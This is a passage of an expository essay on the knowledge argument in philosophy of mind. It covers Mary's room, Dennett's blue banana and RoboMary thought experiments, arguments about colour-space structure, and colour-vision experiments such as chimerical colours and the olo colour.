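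Nagel thought that some things we conceive of from a particular point of view can still be explained physically. A Martian scientist without sight could understand rainbows as physical phenomena, though he could never grasp the human concept of a rainbow, because a rainbow is outside the viewer and he can study it by other means. When a scientist tries to explain experience, however, the point of view is part of what needs explaining. Nagel concluded that nobody yet understood how physicalism could be true, not that it was false. In the preface to the 2024 reissue, he goes further and says that the physical sciences describe nature incompletely, though he thinks a broader kind of science might supply what is missing.

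Nagel's word "objective" can mislead, because people also use it to mean "real". Maxwell (2000) therefore distinguishes two senses. Something is "existentially objective" if it really exists, and "humanly objective" if a person can discover what sort of thing it is without a special sort of experience. When he says that red as seen is a real feature of roses, he means that it is existentially but not humanly objective. Inferring that red as seen is unreal because a Martian could not understand it would confuse the two senses.

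Philosophers usually credit the argument to Nagel and Jackson, and Maxwell has long objected to this. In *Science and meaning* (2002) he quotes a letter in which Nagel says that he had not known of Maxwell's papers and that they "made the central point before anyone else". According to Maxwell, Jackson acknowledged having read the 1968 paper. In his 1966 paper, Maxwell complained that a physicalist description does not tell us "what it is like to be a human being".

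The central point is older than these arguments. In *Subjective knowledge*, Crane quotes Bertrand Russell's 1927 observation that a sighted man knows things a blind man cannot, but "a blind man can know the whole of physics". In *On the Problem of Consciousness*, McLaughlin traces the use of "what it is like" for the character of experience to a 1950 article by B. A. Farrell. In 1966 Paul Meehl described two people with complete knowledge of neurophysiology, one of whom, blind from birth, does not know what red looks like. Maxwell was arguably the first to combine the argument with an explanation of why a complete physics would omit such things. Jackson found the example that made people debate the argument, and he drew a stronger conclusion.

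### Missing knowledge and missing facts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates a weak version of the knowledge argument from a strong one.

| | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Mary has complete physical knowledge about colour vision. | Mary knows all the physical facts about colour vision. |
| On release | She gains some knowledge about colour vision. | She learns some facts about colour vision that she did not know. |
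| Conclusion | Some knowledge about colour vision is not physical knowledge. | Some facts about colour vision are not physical facts. |

Jackson's original wording allows either reading because "physical information" has two meanings, as the philosopher Terence Horgan pointed out in 1984. It can mean information that belongs to an adequate physical theory or follows from one, or it can mean information that concerns only physical things and properties, however it is expressed. Jackson meant the strong version, since only that one contradicts physicalism. A physicalist can accept the weak version, which, like the two-domain distinction, concerns kinds of knowledge.

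The encyclopedia uses the case of a forgetful man to show that the weak conclusion does not imply the strong one. John is in Amsterdam but thinks he is in Venice, and he has forgotten that he is John. He may still know that John is in Amsterdam, perhaps because he has memorised a list of where everybody in the world is. If someone asks him where he is, he will say "Venice". Although the list is complete, his knowledge of where people are is incomplete because he doesn't know where he himself is. When John realises that he is in Amsterdam, many philosophers would say that he has found a new way of knowing a fact he already knew.

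Mary might similarly have known all along, under a description from neuroscience, the fact that she comes to know in a new way when she sees the tomato. On this view, she gains a phenomenal concept, which is a way of thinking about the experience that requires having had it, but learns no new fact. If so, the knowledge argument establishes only its weak conclusion.

John's case shows that we cannot infer a missing fact from missing knowledge without some further reason, but it does not show that Mary learns no new fact. Differences between the two cases might supply that further reason. Other people can know everything about John's whereabouts without being John, and nobody would expect to learn from a list which entry is their own. Mary's new knowledge is not about which person she is. Millions of other people have it too, and in gaining it she seems to learn what their experiences have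 been like all along.

Crane thinks that people like John do learn new facts. His example is Vladimir, who is lost in a forest until he consults his map and compass and says "I am here!" Vladimir has learned something, and if facts are what people learn when they gain this kind of knowledge, he has learned a fact. Crane calls it a subjective fact because a person has to be in a certain position, or have a certain sort of experience, to learn it. He accepts that Mary learns one too, and therefore that not all facts are physical in Jackson's sense. But he denies that this refutes physicalism. He takes physicalism to be a view about what exists rather than how people know it, and Vladimir can learn where he is without there being anything non-physical in the forest.

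Crane and the philosophers who say that Mary learns an old fact in a new way disagree mainly about how to count facts. They agree that a physicalist can admit no book could teach Mary everything. Maxwell's 1968 position is harder to classify, because he held that sensations are brain processes, which sounds like physicalism, but also that those processes have mental features no physical theory can describe.

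In 1995 Jackson argued that if physicalism is true, a rich enough physical account of the world must let one deduce everything else, including the psychological account. A physicalist may object that the sensation of red is a certain brain process in the way that water is H₂O. Nobody could deduce by reasoning alone that water is H₂O, yet water is nothing over and above H₂O. Jackson replied, in an argument that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, that the water example does not support this objection. One cannot deduce that water covers most of the planet from "H₂O covers most of the planet" alone. But one can deduce it if one also knows that H₂O fills the lakes and oceans, looks clear, has little taste and is what people call "water".

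If he is right, a physicalist has to say that Mary could in principle work out what red looks like before she leaves the room. But the water example is less straightforward than it appears, because looking clear and having little taste are matters of how water looks and tastes to people. A physical account can include them only in the sense that people sort water with other clear and tasteless liquids. That may be enough to identify water, but it is not obvious that anything similar could identify the look of red for someone who had never seen it.

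### Does the definition of "physical" do all the work?

Few physicalists deny that people can learn physics without having any particular kind of experience. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart, whose views Maxwell was attacking in both papers, seems to have accepted this. In a passage of *Philosophy and Scientific Realism* (1963) quoted in The New York Review of Books, Smart wrote that extraterrestrials could be expected to share our concepts of length and electric charge, more or less, but not our concepts of colour. Crane adds that if learning physics did require certain very specific experiences, nobody could complete physics until someone had had them, which is a strange thing for a physicalist to believe.

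The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that a person could understand all of physics and still not know what red is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2022 survey by Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner in which 82% of respondents said that Mary would not know this in the room. The result held across a range of demographic groups, so the judgement is not limited to philosophers. But none of the respondents had complete physical knowledge, and Stoljar argues that people may judge this way because they don't know the physical facts that would let Mary work out what red is like. Daniel Dennett denies that she would learn anything by seeing red.

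Maxwell considers a quick argument that could invite the suspicion that he wins by definition. Physical statements are by definition objective, meaning that any rational being could understand them. But a rational being might have a brain in which the process that goes with seeing red could not occur. That being could not understand a statement about red as seen, so no such statement is physical. Maxwell admits that this argument fails if someone rejects the definition, and he offers a second defence that does not rely on it.

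The second defence begins with Maxwell's view that the task of physics is to predict and explain experimental results. He reasons that a term is not physical if this task could never require it. No current theory contains a term for red as seen. A physicist may write that a lamp is red, but the agreed meaning of the word cannot depend on a particular sensation, because nobody can yet compare the sensations different observers have when they look at the lamp. Maxwell does not think physicists will ever need a term for red as seen to explain what instruments record. Current physics may well be wrong in places, but an experiment that required such a term would show that it is wildly wrong.

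This avoids defining physical statements as those that any rational being can understand. But Maxwell also requires that nobody should need a particular kind of sensation to understand an experimental result, which is a very similar restriction. A critic can fairly say that he has moved the restriction from statements to results.

The second defence is still useful because it replaces a definition with a prediction about the future of physics. If the restriction were only a definition, no evidence could count against Maxwell's view. But his claim that physicists can explain every instrument reading without mentioning red as seen could turn out to be false, although nobody has found a reading that requires mentioning it. Most physicalists would make the same prediction.

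Defining "physical" one way or another cannot settle the strong version. Horgan and others use the word broadly, for any truth that the basic physical truths make necessary. They think truths about what red is like are of this kind, and object that it begs the question to assume Mary knows all the physical truths just because she has watched lectures on physics and chemistry. Chalmers suggests using the word narrowly, for truths about the smallest constituents of matter and perhaps those of chemistry. It is then hard to deny that Mary knows all the physical truths, but many truths of biology, such as those about digestion, become "non-physical" too, and nobody thinks they refute physicalism. Someone who uses the narrow sense still has to show that truths about what red is like do not depend on basic physics in the way that truths about digestion do.

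The weak version avoids this problem, because it still holds if one drops the word "physical". Crane makes this point with an idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who remarked that lessons of any sort, not just physics lessons, would fail to teach Mary what red is like. If the mind were a non-physical substance, as René Descartes believed, and Mary read a complete scientific theory of it in her room, she would still not know what red is like. The same limit applies to everything people can learn from books without having had a particular kind of experience, whether the books are about neurons or souls.

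The philosopher Paul Churchland objects that the argument about Mary would work equally well against a science of souls. He says it would make any scientific account of sensory experience impossible, so something must be wrong with it. Crane replies that a complete account of how the senses work could still exist, and that the argument shows only that someone could know this account without knowing what the experiences were like. That seems right, but Churchland's observation still weakens the case against physicalism. If every theory that can be taught leaves Mary equally ignorant, her ignorance is poor evidence against physicalism in particular.

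### If the theory predicts "I see red", what is left to explain?

Suppose that a finished theory predicts and explains everything a viewer will do in response to a tomato. She will pick it out from a pile of green ones, remember its colour the next day and say "I see red". An opponent may say that nothing is left to explain, and that the look of red is simply whatever makes people behave in these ways.

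Functionalism makes the most sense of this objection. As Maxwell describes it, the mental side of a brain process is only its part in controlling what a person or animal does. To perceive is to detect features of the surroundings, to desire is to settle on goals, and so on. Anything whose brain is sophisticated enough to make it act just as a conscious person does is therefore conscious, and zombies are impossible. Maxwell grants that functionalism, if true, would solve the main philosophical problems of consciousness all at once. Smart held instead that sensations are brain processes, but he felt the same pressure to leave nothing out. In *Sensations and Brain Processes*, he noted that sensations seemed to be the one sort of thing the physicalist picture omitted, and wrote that he "just cannot believe that this can be so".

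Maxwell concedes much of the objection. In 1968 he held that physicists can in principle explain why a sensation occurs by explaining a brain process, because the sensation is that process. No further causal law is needed to connect the two, just as none is needed to connect water with H₂O. But the physical explanation does not describe the process *as* a sensation. That requires the additional, non-physical information that the process is the sensation of red. Maxwell thinks people find this mysterious only because they expect physics to do a non-physical job.

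He also asks what we learn by predicting someone's behaviour. A scientist might use knowledge of the brain to predict whether a person will be able to tell two of her own brain processes apart. The scientist would then know that the two sensations were different, but not what either was like. In the colour-match example, a blind physicist can predict that a border will become visible when the experimenter doubles the red light, but she does not learn from this how the disc looks on either side of it.

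Predicting that someone will say "I see red" is different from understanding the sentence, as Feigl's Martian illustrates. Smart had proposed a way of understanding such reports that a blind person could share. On his account, when someone has a yellowish-orange after-image, she reports only that something is going on in her like what goes on when she really sees a yellowish-orange patch in normal light. Smart (2006) was still giving a similar account nearly fifty years later. Maxwell replies that the person with the after-image knows a little more than this, because for her it is just as if she were seeing such a patch, and nobody else can understand that without understanding "yellowish-orange".

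Whether this reply works depends on what the colour word means. Maxwell allows that in ordinary conversation "yellowish-orange" may refer only to the colour people pick out when they sort things. If it does, a blind person can understand the whole report, and Smart is right about what the speaker communicates. The report then cannot show that the functionalist has left something out, so Maxwell has to rely on what each person knows from having seen colours.

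Nagel thinks functionalists leave something out because one could ascribe the same functional states to robots that "behaved like people though they experienced nothing". He does not deny that experiences cause behaviour, only that their role in causing it is all there is to them. He also notes that a physicist can explain what a rainbow is and set aside the way it looks as an effect on human minds. This strategy fails for the mind itself, because we cannot treat the way things look as an effect on some further mind.

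A functionalist will reply that the robots Nagel describes are impossible, however easy they are to imagine, and that the look of red is an effect within the brain that a finished theory would explain like any other. Maxwell says that his argument from blindness shows "decisively" that functionalism is false, but it does so only if a blind person who understood the control role of every process in a sighted brain would still not know what red is. A consistent functionalist has to deny this, and so has to accept the surprising consequence that a sufficiently good student could learn what red looks like from a Braille book.

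## Could someone work out the look of red from the theory?

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett accepted this consequence. He argued that someone who knew everything physical about colour vision would know what red looks like before seeing it, and that people find this absurd only because they underestimate how much "everything" includes.

### The blue banana

Dennett made his case in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) by changing the end of Jackson's story. Frankish's Open University textbook *Consciousness* (2005) reprints the passage. Mary's captors decide to let her see colours and, as a trick, make her first coloured object a bright blue banana. She tells them at once that bananas are yellow and this one is blue. Before they brought it in, she explains, she had written down exactly what impression a yellow object and a blue object would make on her nervous system, so she knew which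 thoughts each would lead her to have. The banana gave her the thoughts she had listed for blue.

Dennett claims only that his ending, in which Mary learns nothing, is as legitimate as Jackson's, so Jackson's does not prove that she learns something. He thinks that people who picture Mary marvelling at her first rose are picturing someone who merely knows a great deal, perhaps all of today's neuroscience. He compares this to working out what it would mean to own everything by imagining someone very rich.

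Dennett also sketches how Mary might do it. She already knows black, white and grey by sight, and she knows in neurophysiological terms what every colour will do to her nervous system. She only has to identify those effects "from the inside". Suppose some reaction occurs in her brain only when she sees yellow, and she can notice whether it is occurring. If it is absent, she can conclude that the colour in front of her is not yellow. Dennett argues that anyone who allows her this much should allow her the rest, because she knows all the reactions, not just one.

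The obvious reply is that Mary has worked out the name of a colour she is looking at, which is different from knowing beforehand how it looks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which she uses a brain scanner, sees that her brain activity matches that of people looking at blue things, and avoids the trap. Much like the blind engineer with her sorting apparatus, Mary identifies the colour by how it is sorted, except that her own brain is now part of the apparatus.

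The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops the reply further. If Mary looks at a red patch and reasons that this must be what people call red, she immediately gains many beliefs about that look, such as that roses produce it in other people. She can form these beliefs only because she now has a phenomenal concept of red to combine with what she learned in the room. So there was something she did not know in the room, even though she never misidentifies a colour after leaving it.

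Dennett complains in *Sweet Dreams* that many readers missed his point, which was that Mary had worked out exactly what seeing blue would be like before she saw the banana. He jokes that her proof took 4,765 steps for red and only another 300 for green, and he challenges his opponents to show that no such proof exists. But the banana story gives no evidence that such a proof exists, because Mary would spot the trick just as quickly if she had only inferred the name of the colour from her reactions.

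Dennett doubts that knowing everything about how one would react to red really differs from knowing what seeing red is like. If Mary knows everything she would say and do, he finds it far from clear that she would not know what the experience would be like. Feigl's Martian, who can write out the widow's words about her grief without knowing what grief is like, seems to be a counterexample. Dennett would presumably answer that people who judge the Martian ignorant have again failed to imagine how much he knows. Dennett could say the same about any perfect predictor who lacks the experience, so it is hard to see what could settle the matter.

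### Could a long enough description do it?

Dennett asked for an argument that Mary could not work out how colours look, and the philosopher William Lycan offered him one. According to Lycan, what it is like to see blue is ineffable, or at least very hard to put into words, so people end up saying that it is like *this*. Nobody can deduce what "this" refers to from impersonal scientific information, so Mary cannot either.

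Dennett replies that a thing can be very hard to describe without being impossible to describe. Someone who had never seen or touched a triangle could learn what to expect from a few words, and would recognise the first one they came across. He thinks a novelist can convey Paris by moonlight in a few thousand words. Mary can read a treatise of ten billion words as easily as other people read a sentence, so he asks why one couldn't convey blue to her. His other example is a cardboard box torn in two. The torn edge contains so much information that the only practical way to detect its shape is to see whether the other half fits, but the shape could in principle be described.

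These comparisons mostly involve shapes, and a full description of a shape gives lengths, angles and positions. A longer description of the torn edge brings the reader closer to it by giving more of what the edge consists of. It is not clear that adding words about cone signals and neurons brings the reader closer to the look of blue in the same way. Dennett is right, though, that Lycan asserts without proof that no description could convey that look.

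### RoboMary

Dennett's fullest attempt to show how Mary might succeed appeared in 2007 and is also a chapter of *Sweet Dreams*. He replaces her with a robot because it is easier to say exactly what a robot does with its knowledge. RoboMary is a standard Mark 19 robot, except that her cameras are black-and-white. Other Mark 19s see in colour, and she has the rest of their hardware, including the registers that briefly store a code for the colour of each point in view.

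While she waits for colour cameras, RoboMary learns everything about colour vision in Mark 19s, including the codes they use for a million shades. She then writes software that adds colour to the images from her cameras. When she looks at a ripe banana, the software finds the code that ripe bananas normally produce and inserts it in the right parts of the image. She compares the contents of her registers with those of other Mark 19s looking at the same objects, and corrects her software wherever they differ. After the colour cameras are installed, she switches the software off and notices no difference, so she has to check that the new cameras are in place.

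Dennett thinks the objection that a robot has no colour experiences begs the question, since on his view human beings are a kind of robot too. A more natural objection is that RoboMary has given herself colour experiences early, just as Mary could by rubbing her closed eyes until she saw coloured patches. Dennett replies that the software is only RoboMary's way of using her imagination, which Mary is also allowed to use.

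Dennett presses the point with another story, in which Mary daydreams for hours, stumbles on what it is like to see red, and confirms it against everything she knows. When someone shows her three coloured circles, she picks out the red one. If she has worked out what red is like without any experience of red, Jackson is wrong. Jackson's defenders can reply that imagining red counts as experiencing it, which would make him right. Dennett thinks this reply makes the argument trivial, because they will let nothing count as knowing what red is like unless it also counts as an experience of red.

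To avoid the difficulty, he describes a second robot, Locked RoboMary, whose registers accept only shades of grey. The code for each grey is a number below a thousand, and a subroutine that she cannot alter filters out all the others. She can neither see red nor imagine it, so she proceeds as follows:

1. She uses spare memory to build a complete model of herself, just as she would model another robot. The model's colour system is not locked.
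2. She looks at a ripe tomato, which appears grey to her, and records all the effects this has on the rest of her system. Dennett calls her total response state A.
3. She works out how the model would respond to the same tomato if it saw the tomato in colour. This is state B.
4. She notes every difference between A and B, and adjusts herself until she is in state B.

State B is the state that an experience of red would have left her in, not the experience itself. Similarly, a person who saw a tomato yesterday is in a different state today from someone who never saw one. Dennett concludes that she now knows what it is like to see a red tomato and will not be surprised when someone unlocks her colour system.

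### Is entering the state a deduction?

Alter, in *Phenomenal Knowledge Without Experience*, accepts that Locked RoboMary ends up knowing what red is like, but denies that she deduces it. He compares two people who learn that the angles of a trapezoid add up to 360 degrees. One proves it from Euclid's axioms. The other uses a device that puts people in the brain state of someone who knows the answer, but works only if they think about the axioms for a few seconds. Both people use the axioms and end up with the same knowledge, but only the first deduces it. Alter thinks RoboMary is like the person with the device.

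Alter and Sven Walter raised this objection to a draft of Dennett's article, and Dennett replied that it relied on an "improbable and extravagant distinction" between deduction and other ways a knowledgeable person can enlighten herself. He has a point, because proving a theorem changes a person's brain too. RoboMary also has excellent reasons for thinking state B is the right one, so she isn't relying on luck.

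But calculating state B and making the adjustments that put her in it are separate steps. Suppose she finishes the calculation on Monday night and makes the adjustments on Tuesday morning. On Monday she has a complete and correct description of B. If she already knows what red looks like, she doesn't need the adjustments to find out. If she finds out only on Tuesday, the description was not enough. Dennett places the knowledge after the adjustments, which suggests that predictive knowledge is not sufficient even in his version of the story.

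Alter similarly argues that Mary should be as puzzled about state B as she is about seeing red. She could study RoboMary in the black-and-white room and learn every physical detail of B, but for all she could tell, RoboMary might now know what green is like rather than red. He thinks the difficulty is general. If the state Mary enters contains information about how red looks, she got that information by entering the state, not by deduction. If it does not, it is hard to see how the state would help her.

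Michael Beaton also argues, in the abstract of *What RoboDennett still doesn't know* (2005), that Dennett's reasoning fails, though not because of a simple ambiguity in the word "knows". He thinks the outcome depends on Dennett's view that no fact settles what a subjective experience is. If Dennett is right about that, it makes little sense to ask whether RoboMary has the look of red or only the dispositions that go with it.

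RoboMary doesn't help decide whether physicalism is true. Most opponents of physicalism accept that experiences depend on brains by some law of nature, so they too would expect putting a brain into the right state to give it the corresponding knowledge. Physicalists who accept only the weak version of the knowledge argument can expect the same.

Dennett's example of Swamp Mary shows a flaw in a common way of stating the case against deduction, which is that nobody could know what red is like without having seen it. A bolt of lightning happens to rearrange Mary's brain into exactly the state that seeing a rose would have produced. She has never seen red, but it seems arbitrary to deny that she knows what it is like, since her brain is now just like that of someone who saw a rose yesterday. Alter agrees, and cites a similar case that Peter Unger described in 1966, in which scientists build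 an exact copy of a man who has seen red. But he points out that the knowledge argument needs only the claim that nobody can deduce what red is like from physical facts, not the claim that experience is the only way to learn it.

The change affects Maxwell's argument from blindness. One of its premises is that nobody can fully understand "red", in the sense of red as seen, without having had the visual sensation of red. If Swamp Mary understands the word in that sense, the premise is false. Maxwell can replace it with the weaker premise that nobody can come to understand the word just by learning physics. His conclusion still follows, because a blind physicist who had mastered the complete theory would not understand the word.

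### The missing shade of blue

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume gave the best-known example of someone knowing what a colour looks like without having seen it. He imagined a person who has seen every shade of blue except one. If someone set out all the others in order, Hume thought, the person could notice the gap and form an idea of the missing shade. Alter thinks this may be a real deduction from what the person knows about the look of the neighbouring shades. He adds that someone who had seen red, white and blue only separately might be able to deduce what the American flag looks like from a detailed description.

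In both cases the person begins with knowledge of how some colours look, whereas Mary begins with black, white and grey. A simple model shows how little these give her. Describe each colour with three numbers, the first for how reddish or greenish it is, the second for how yellowish or bluish, and the third for how light. Positive numbers stand for red and yellow, and negative ones for green and blue. If the shades on either side of the gap are (0, −6, 5) and (0, −8, 5), the missing blue is their average:

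½(0, −6, 5) + ½(0, −8, 5) = (0, −7, 5)

Every grey has the form (0, 0, w), where w is its lightness. If Mary combines two greys in any proportions p and q, she gets

p(0, 0, u) + q(0, 0, v) = (0, 0, pu + qv)

which is another grey, even if p or q is negative. She could fill in a missing grey by Hume's method, but she could never reach a red such as (8, 0, 5). The colour-vision researchers who doubt that Hering's four hues are special would choose different axes, but the result depends only on the greys forming a line in a space that has more than one dimension.

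If anything, the model overstates what a person could imagine. It implies that someone who had seen only grey and red could picture green, because green (−8, 0, 5) is twice grey (0, 0, 5) minus red (8, 0, 5), but few people would expect that to be possible.

### Telling red from green by the shape of colour space

Mary could also begin with the whole pattern of resemblances among colours. She knows from other people's judgements that red is more like orange than like green, and that orange looks like a mixture while red does not. The philosopher C. L. Hardin argued in 1992 that she would recognise colours when she first saw them. His view relies on the arrangement of colours being asymmetrical.

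To see why that matters, suppose that the arrangement were perfectly symmetrical, so that exchanging red with green, and everything reddish with everything greenish, left all the resemblances unchanged. Every statement about how red relates to other colours would then have an exact counterpart about green. Mary could know all the relations and still be unable to use them to tell which of two unlabelled blocks was red. In general, a rearrangement f of the colours preserves the pattern if

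d(f(x), f(y)) = d(x, y)

for every pair of colours x and y, where d(x, y) measures how different they look. If the only rearrangement that satisfies this leaves every colour where it is, then each colour has a description, in terms of its relations to the others, that fits no other colour.

There are good reasons to think that the hues in human colour space cannot be exchanged without changing its structure. Red cannot change places with orange because every orange looks partly red and partly yellow, as a handout on Hardin in the MIT Open Learning Library explains. *Explaining Colour Phenomenology* uses further constraints to rule out exchanges among the four unmixed hues. Warm hues have to correspond to warm ones and cool hues to cool ones, so red cannot change places with green. Another asymmetry appears to rule out the remaining possibility, exchanging red with yellow and green with blue.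 Differences between yellow and blue would also help to rule it out. For example, yellow turns brown or olive when it is darkened, while blue still looks blue.

Mary could use all this if her captors gave her a large box of unlabelled coloured chips. She would arrange them by similarity, find the four that looked unmixed, see which of them became brownish in its darker versions, and label that one yellow. She could then name the other colours from their positions in the arrangement. Given only one red chip and one green chip, she would have much less information, though she might still notice that one looked warmer.

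She does all of this by looking at the chips. Before she looks, she knows from the structure where red is in relation to the other colours, how similar it is to each, and what it contrasts with. She is like someone with an unlabelled map of a country that has a very irregular coastline. When she travels there, she can match each bay to its place on the map without asking anyone, but the map didn't show her what the bays look like. The philosopher Joseph Levine made a related criticism of Hardin in 1991, arguing that the asymmetries do not explain why green looks the way it does rather than the way red does.

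If the look of red is nothing more than its place among the colours, a person blind from birth could learn what red looks like by exploring a wire model of the whole arrangement with her fingers. That would be just as surprising as her learning it from a Braille book.

Hue seems to cause more trouble here than the other dimensions of colour. *Why Do Colours Look The Way They Do?* notes that people have long imagined that one person might see green where another sees red, and asks what makes hue so peculiar compared with brightness or saturation. In Mary's case, this is partly because her black-and-white screen shows her brightness and one end of the saturation scale, which runs from grey to the most vivid colours. Nothing on the screen has a hue, so she has no example to start from.

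### What if the decisive facts are still undiscovered?

Dennett thinks that people underestimate how much Mary knows. The philosopher Daniel Stoljar suggests, in his *ignorance hypothesis*, that there may also be a kind of physical fact, still unknown to us, from which she could deduce what red is like. If so, we are in no position to say that she couldn't, because she knows the facts of that kind and we don't.

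Chemistry offers a precedent. When Broad wrote about silver chloride, physicists had only begun to develop the quantum mechanics that such deductions require. Asked what a chemist who knew "all the physical facts" could deduce, he might well have imagined one who knew only the physics of 1925, and so misjudged the answer.

In 2019, Tom McClelland used the hypothesis to pose a dilemma for defenders of the knowledge argument. If they cannot give reasons to think that an ideal, completed science would not entail what red is like, nobody should accept the argument. If they can, the argument is redundant, because those reasons would be enough to defeat physicalism without the story of Mary.

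A person can sometimes judge what a complete body of information would leave out without knowing the details. We can tell without reading the forgetful John's list that he won't be able to work out from it which entry is his own, because of the kind of information it contains. A defender of the knowledge argument therefore needs a similar reason that applies to all physical information, including what physicists have yet to discover.

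Alter criticises the ignorance hypothesis in detail in his 2023 book. If all physical knowledge is structural, as he proposes, then future physicists will discover only more structure, which will add to the unlabelled map and still not show Mary what red looks like. Maxwell's condition would support a similar conclusion without the claim that physics is purely structural, since a blind person could understand any new fact that met it. A defender of the ignorance hypothesis can respond that the missing facts may be physical in some wider sense. But the wider the sense, the less reason we have to think Mary could learn those facts from lectures in a black-and-white room.

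A defender of the knowledge argument who relies on a general reason like this has to accept McClelland's charge of redundancy. The charge does little harm, because an example can help people understand an argument that doesn't need it. The reason would not defeat physicalism by itself, since many physicalists deny that the look of red has to be deducible from physics. It would directly support the two-domain distinction, which never depended on Mary alone.

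### What people say about Mary

Dennett never denied that most people expect Mary to learn something. He called the expectation a piece of folk psychology with nothing but tradition in its favour. In a 2022 survey reported in *Who knows what Mary Knew?*, Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner put a version of Jackson's story to members of the US general population, and 82% shared the expectation, significantly more than if they had answered at random.

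The result is weak evidence about whether the majority is right, because Dennett and Stoljar both predict that most people will answer this way. Dennett says people do so because they imagine a woman who knows a lot rather than one who knows everything, and the overall percentage cannot show which one the respondents had in mind. Researchers could test this by giving some people a much fuller account of what Mary knows and seeing whether fewer of them say she has something left to learn.

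## New colours and restored colour vision in the laboratory

Vision researchers have produced colour sensations that ordinary light cannot cause, doctors have given some cone function to people who grew up with none, and other researchers have tested what people blind from birth know about colour. These cases make it possible to compare what a theory predicted with what people found out only by looking, although nobody could raise a scientist in a black-and-white room and ask what she learned on leaving it.

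### A blue as dark as black

Paul Churchland thinks a physical theory can predict the character of experiences nobody has had yet. In *Chimerical Colors* (2007), he tried to prove this with colours that no surface could have. His argument, first published in a journal in 2005, starts from a standard model of the opponent channels and works out what should happen when some of the cells are tired.

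In this model, which the psychologists Leo Hurvich and Dorothea Jameson developed, three kinds of cell receive signals from the cones. Each cell's activity can range from 0 to 100 and rests at 50. If L, M and S are the cone responses, also on a scale from 0 to 100, and B is the brightness of the surroundings, the activities are

R = 50 + (L − M)/2

Y = 50 + (L + M)/4 − S/2

W = 50 + (L + M + S)/6 − B/2

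R values above 50 correspond to reddish colours and values below 50 to greenish ones. Y works the same way for yellow and blue, and W for light and dark. Written as (R, Y, W), middle grey is (50, 50, 50) and the darkest black is (50, 50, 0).

According to these equations, no surface can be as dark as the darkest black and still have a hue. W can reach 0 only if B is 100 and L, M and S are all 0. R and Y are then both exactly 50, so the surface has no hue.

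Tired cells change this. Churchland assumes that cells forced away from 50 for a long time drift back towards it, and that they then respond to the next stimulus with an error equal to the drift. Someone who stares at a vivid yellow disc for twenty seconds drives Y close to 100. If Y drifts back to 60, which is as far as R drifts in Churchland's own example with a red disc, the cells have a deficit of 40. When she looks at a black square, the deficit adds to the normal response:

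(50, 50, 0) + (0, −40, 0) = (50, 10, 0)

W has the value for the darkest black, but Y is nearly as low as it is for a vivid blue, which Churchland puts at (50, 0, 35). The viewer should therefore see an after-image that is clearly bluish yet as dark as the black around it. Churchland calls such colours chimerical.

The model also predicts how the after-image will fade. In this example the Y cells are tired, so the blueness should fade while the darkness stays. Staring at white and then looking at a blue surface can also produce the dark blue, but this tires the W cells, so the darkness should fade while the blueness stays. Staring at red and then looking at white should produce a green as bright as the white, which would seem to glow. Staring at a pale blue-green and then looking at orange should produce an orange more intense than any surface could show. The same method should work poorly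 for red and green, because a vivid red or green already drives R close to its limit.

Pairing 53 colours to stare at with 53 backgrounds gives 2,809 combinations. In *Neurophilosophy at Work*, the book that contains the chapter, Churchland reports that he tried 280 of them and that the model did strikingly well. He also warns readers not to treat their own reactions to his colour plates as adequate evidence, and asks vision psychologists to test many people who don't know the theory.

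Churchland's explanation of the after-images now looks doubtful. He attributed them to the opponent cells rather than the cones, partly because he thought this explanation fitted the colours people see much better. Witzel's measurements suggest that the cones produce them, and in the University of Southampton's *Demystifying a visual illusion* (2025), he says he can now rule out the other parts of the visual system "for certain".

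This matters for the very dark blue. Suppose that staring at yellow simply halves the responses of the L and M cones. Printed black reflects a little light, say enough to excite each kind of cone to a level of 4. The tired eye would then give L = 2, M = 2 and S = 4, so

Y = 50 + (2 + 2)/4 − 4/2 = 49

which is hardly blue at all, whereas tired opponent cells gave 10. Real cones do more than scale their responses up and down, so this crude calculation does not refute Churchland's prediction. But it does mean that nobody should take the prediction as established until someone has measured the after-image on black as carefully as Witzel measured others.

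Even if the prediction is right in every detail, the equations give only the numbers (50, 10, 0). To get from these to "a very dark blue", Churchland must also assume that a colour sensation simply is a pattern of activity in these cells. He doesn't claim to have proved this. He compares it to the nineteenth-century identification of light with electromagnetic waves, which implied the seemingly contradictory idea of invisible light at wavelengths far from the visible ones. Heinrich Hertz later confirmed this implication by producing and detecting radio waves. With his assumption in place, Churchland can describe the new sensation by its position relative to familiar ones.

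Mary could predict that people will call the after-image bluish and as black as its surroundings, and say how their descriptions will change over the next few seconds. A reader who has seen blue and black learns more from the same prediction because she can try to imagine them together, much as Hume's observer fills in a missing shade from its neighbours.

Churchland is right that a theory can yield specific and surprising predictions about how things will look, if it includes a rule connecting brain activity with sensations. His rule is far simpler than Maxwell's ten billion postulates, because it covers every colour at once. But people who had already seen colours had to supply the entries that link the numbers to how colours look. Horst (2005), in *Modeling, Localization and the Explanation of Phenomenal Properties*, similarly thinks that models of vision in general explain some facts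 about experience, such as why the space of human colours has its shape, but not why experiences feel as they do. Havrilla (2013), in *Complementing Churchland's Novel Strategy*, objects that Churchland's use of novel predictions is ambiguous. Correct predictions may be good evidence that sensations are brain activity without explaining why a low value of Y looks blue.

Another experiment went against the theory. R is a single number, which cannot be above and below 50 at once, so the model rules out a reddish green. In 1983 Hewitt Crane and Thomas Piantanida held an image of adjoining coloured stripes still on the retina, which makes borders fade. According to Scientific American's *"Impossible" Colors*, the border between the opposed colours disappeared, and some people reported seeing reddish greens and yellowish blues, while others saw textures such as blue glitter on yellow. These reports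 gave researchers a reason to change the theory. A blind scientist could understand them well enough to see that they conflicted with the model, without knowing what a reddish green looked like.

### Olo

Fong and colleagues tried to produce a new colour more directly, by aiming light at individual cones, because no ordinary light excites the M cones alone. They first mapped a patch of one to two thousand cones in each participant's retina and identified the type of each. An infrared camera then tracked the eye's constant small movements while a laser delivered about a hundred thousand pulses a second to the chosen cones. They named the colour that would result from exciting only M cones "olo", after the proportions 0 : 1 : 0.

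The five participants looked slightly to one side of a small square, about as wide as a thumbnail at arm's length, and turned dials to make a second square match it. The two squares appeared alternately in the same place so that both would stimulate the same cones. The participants made 222 matches in all, to olo and to other colours that the device produced.

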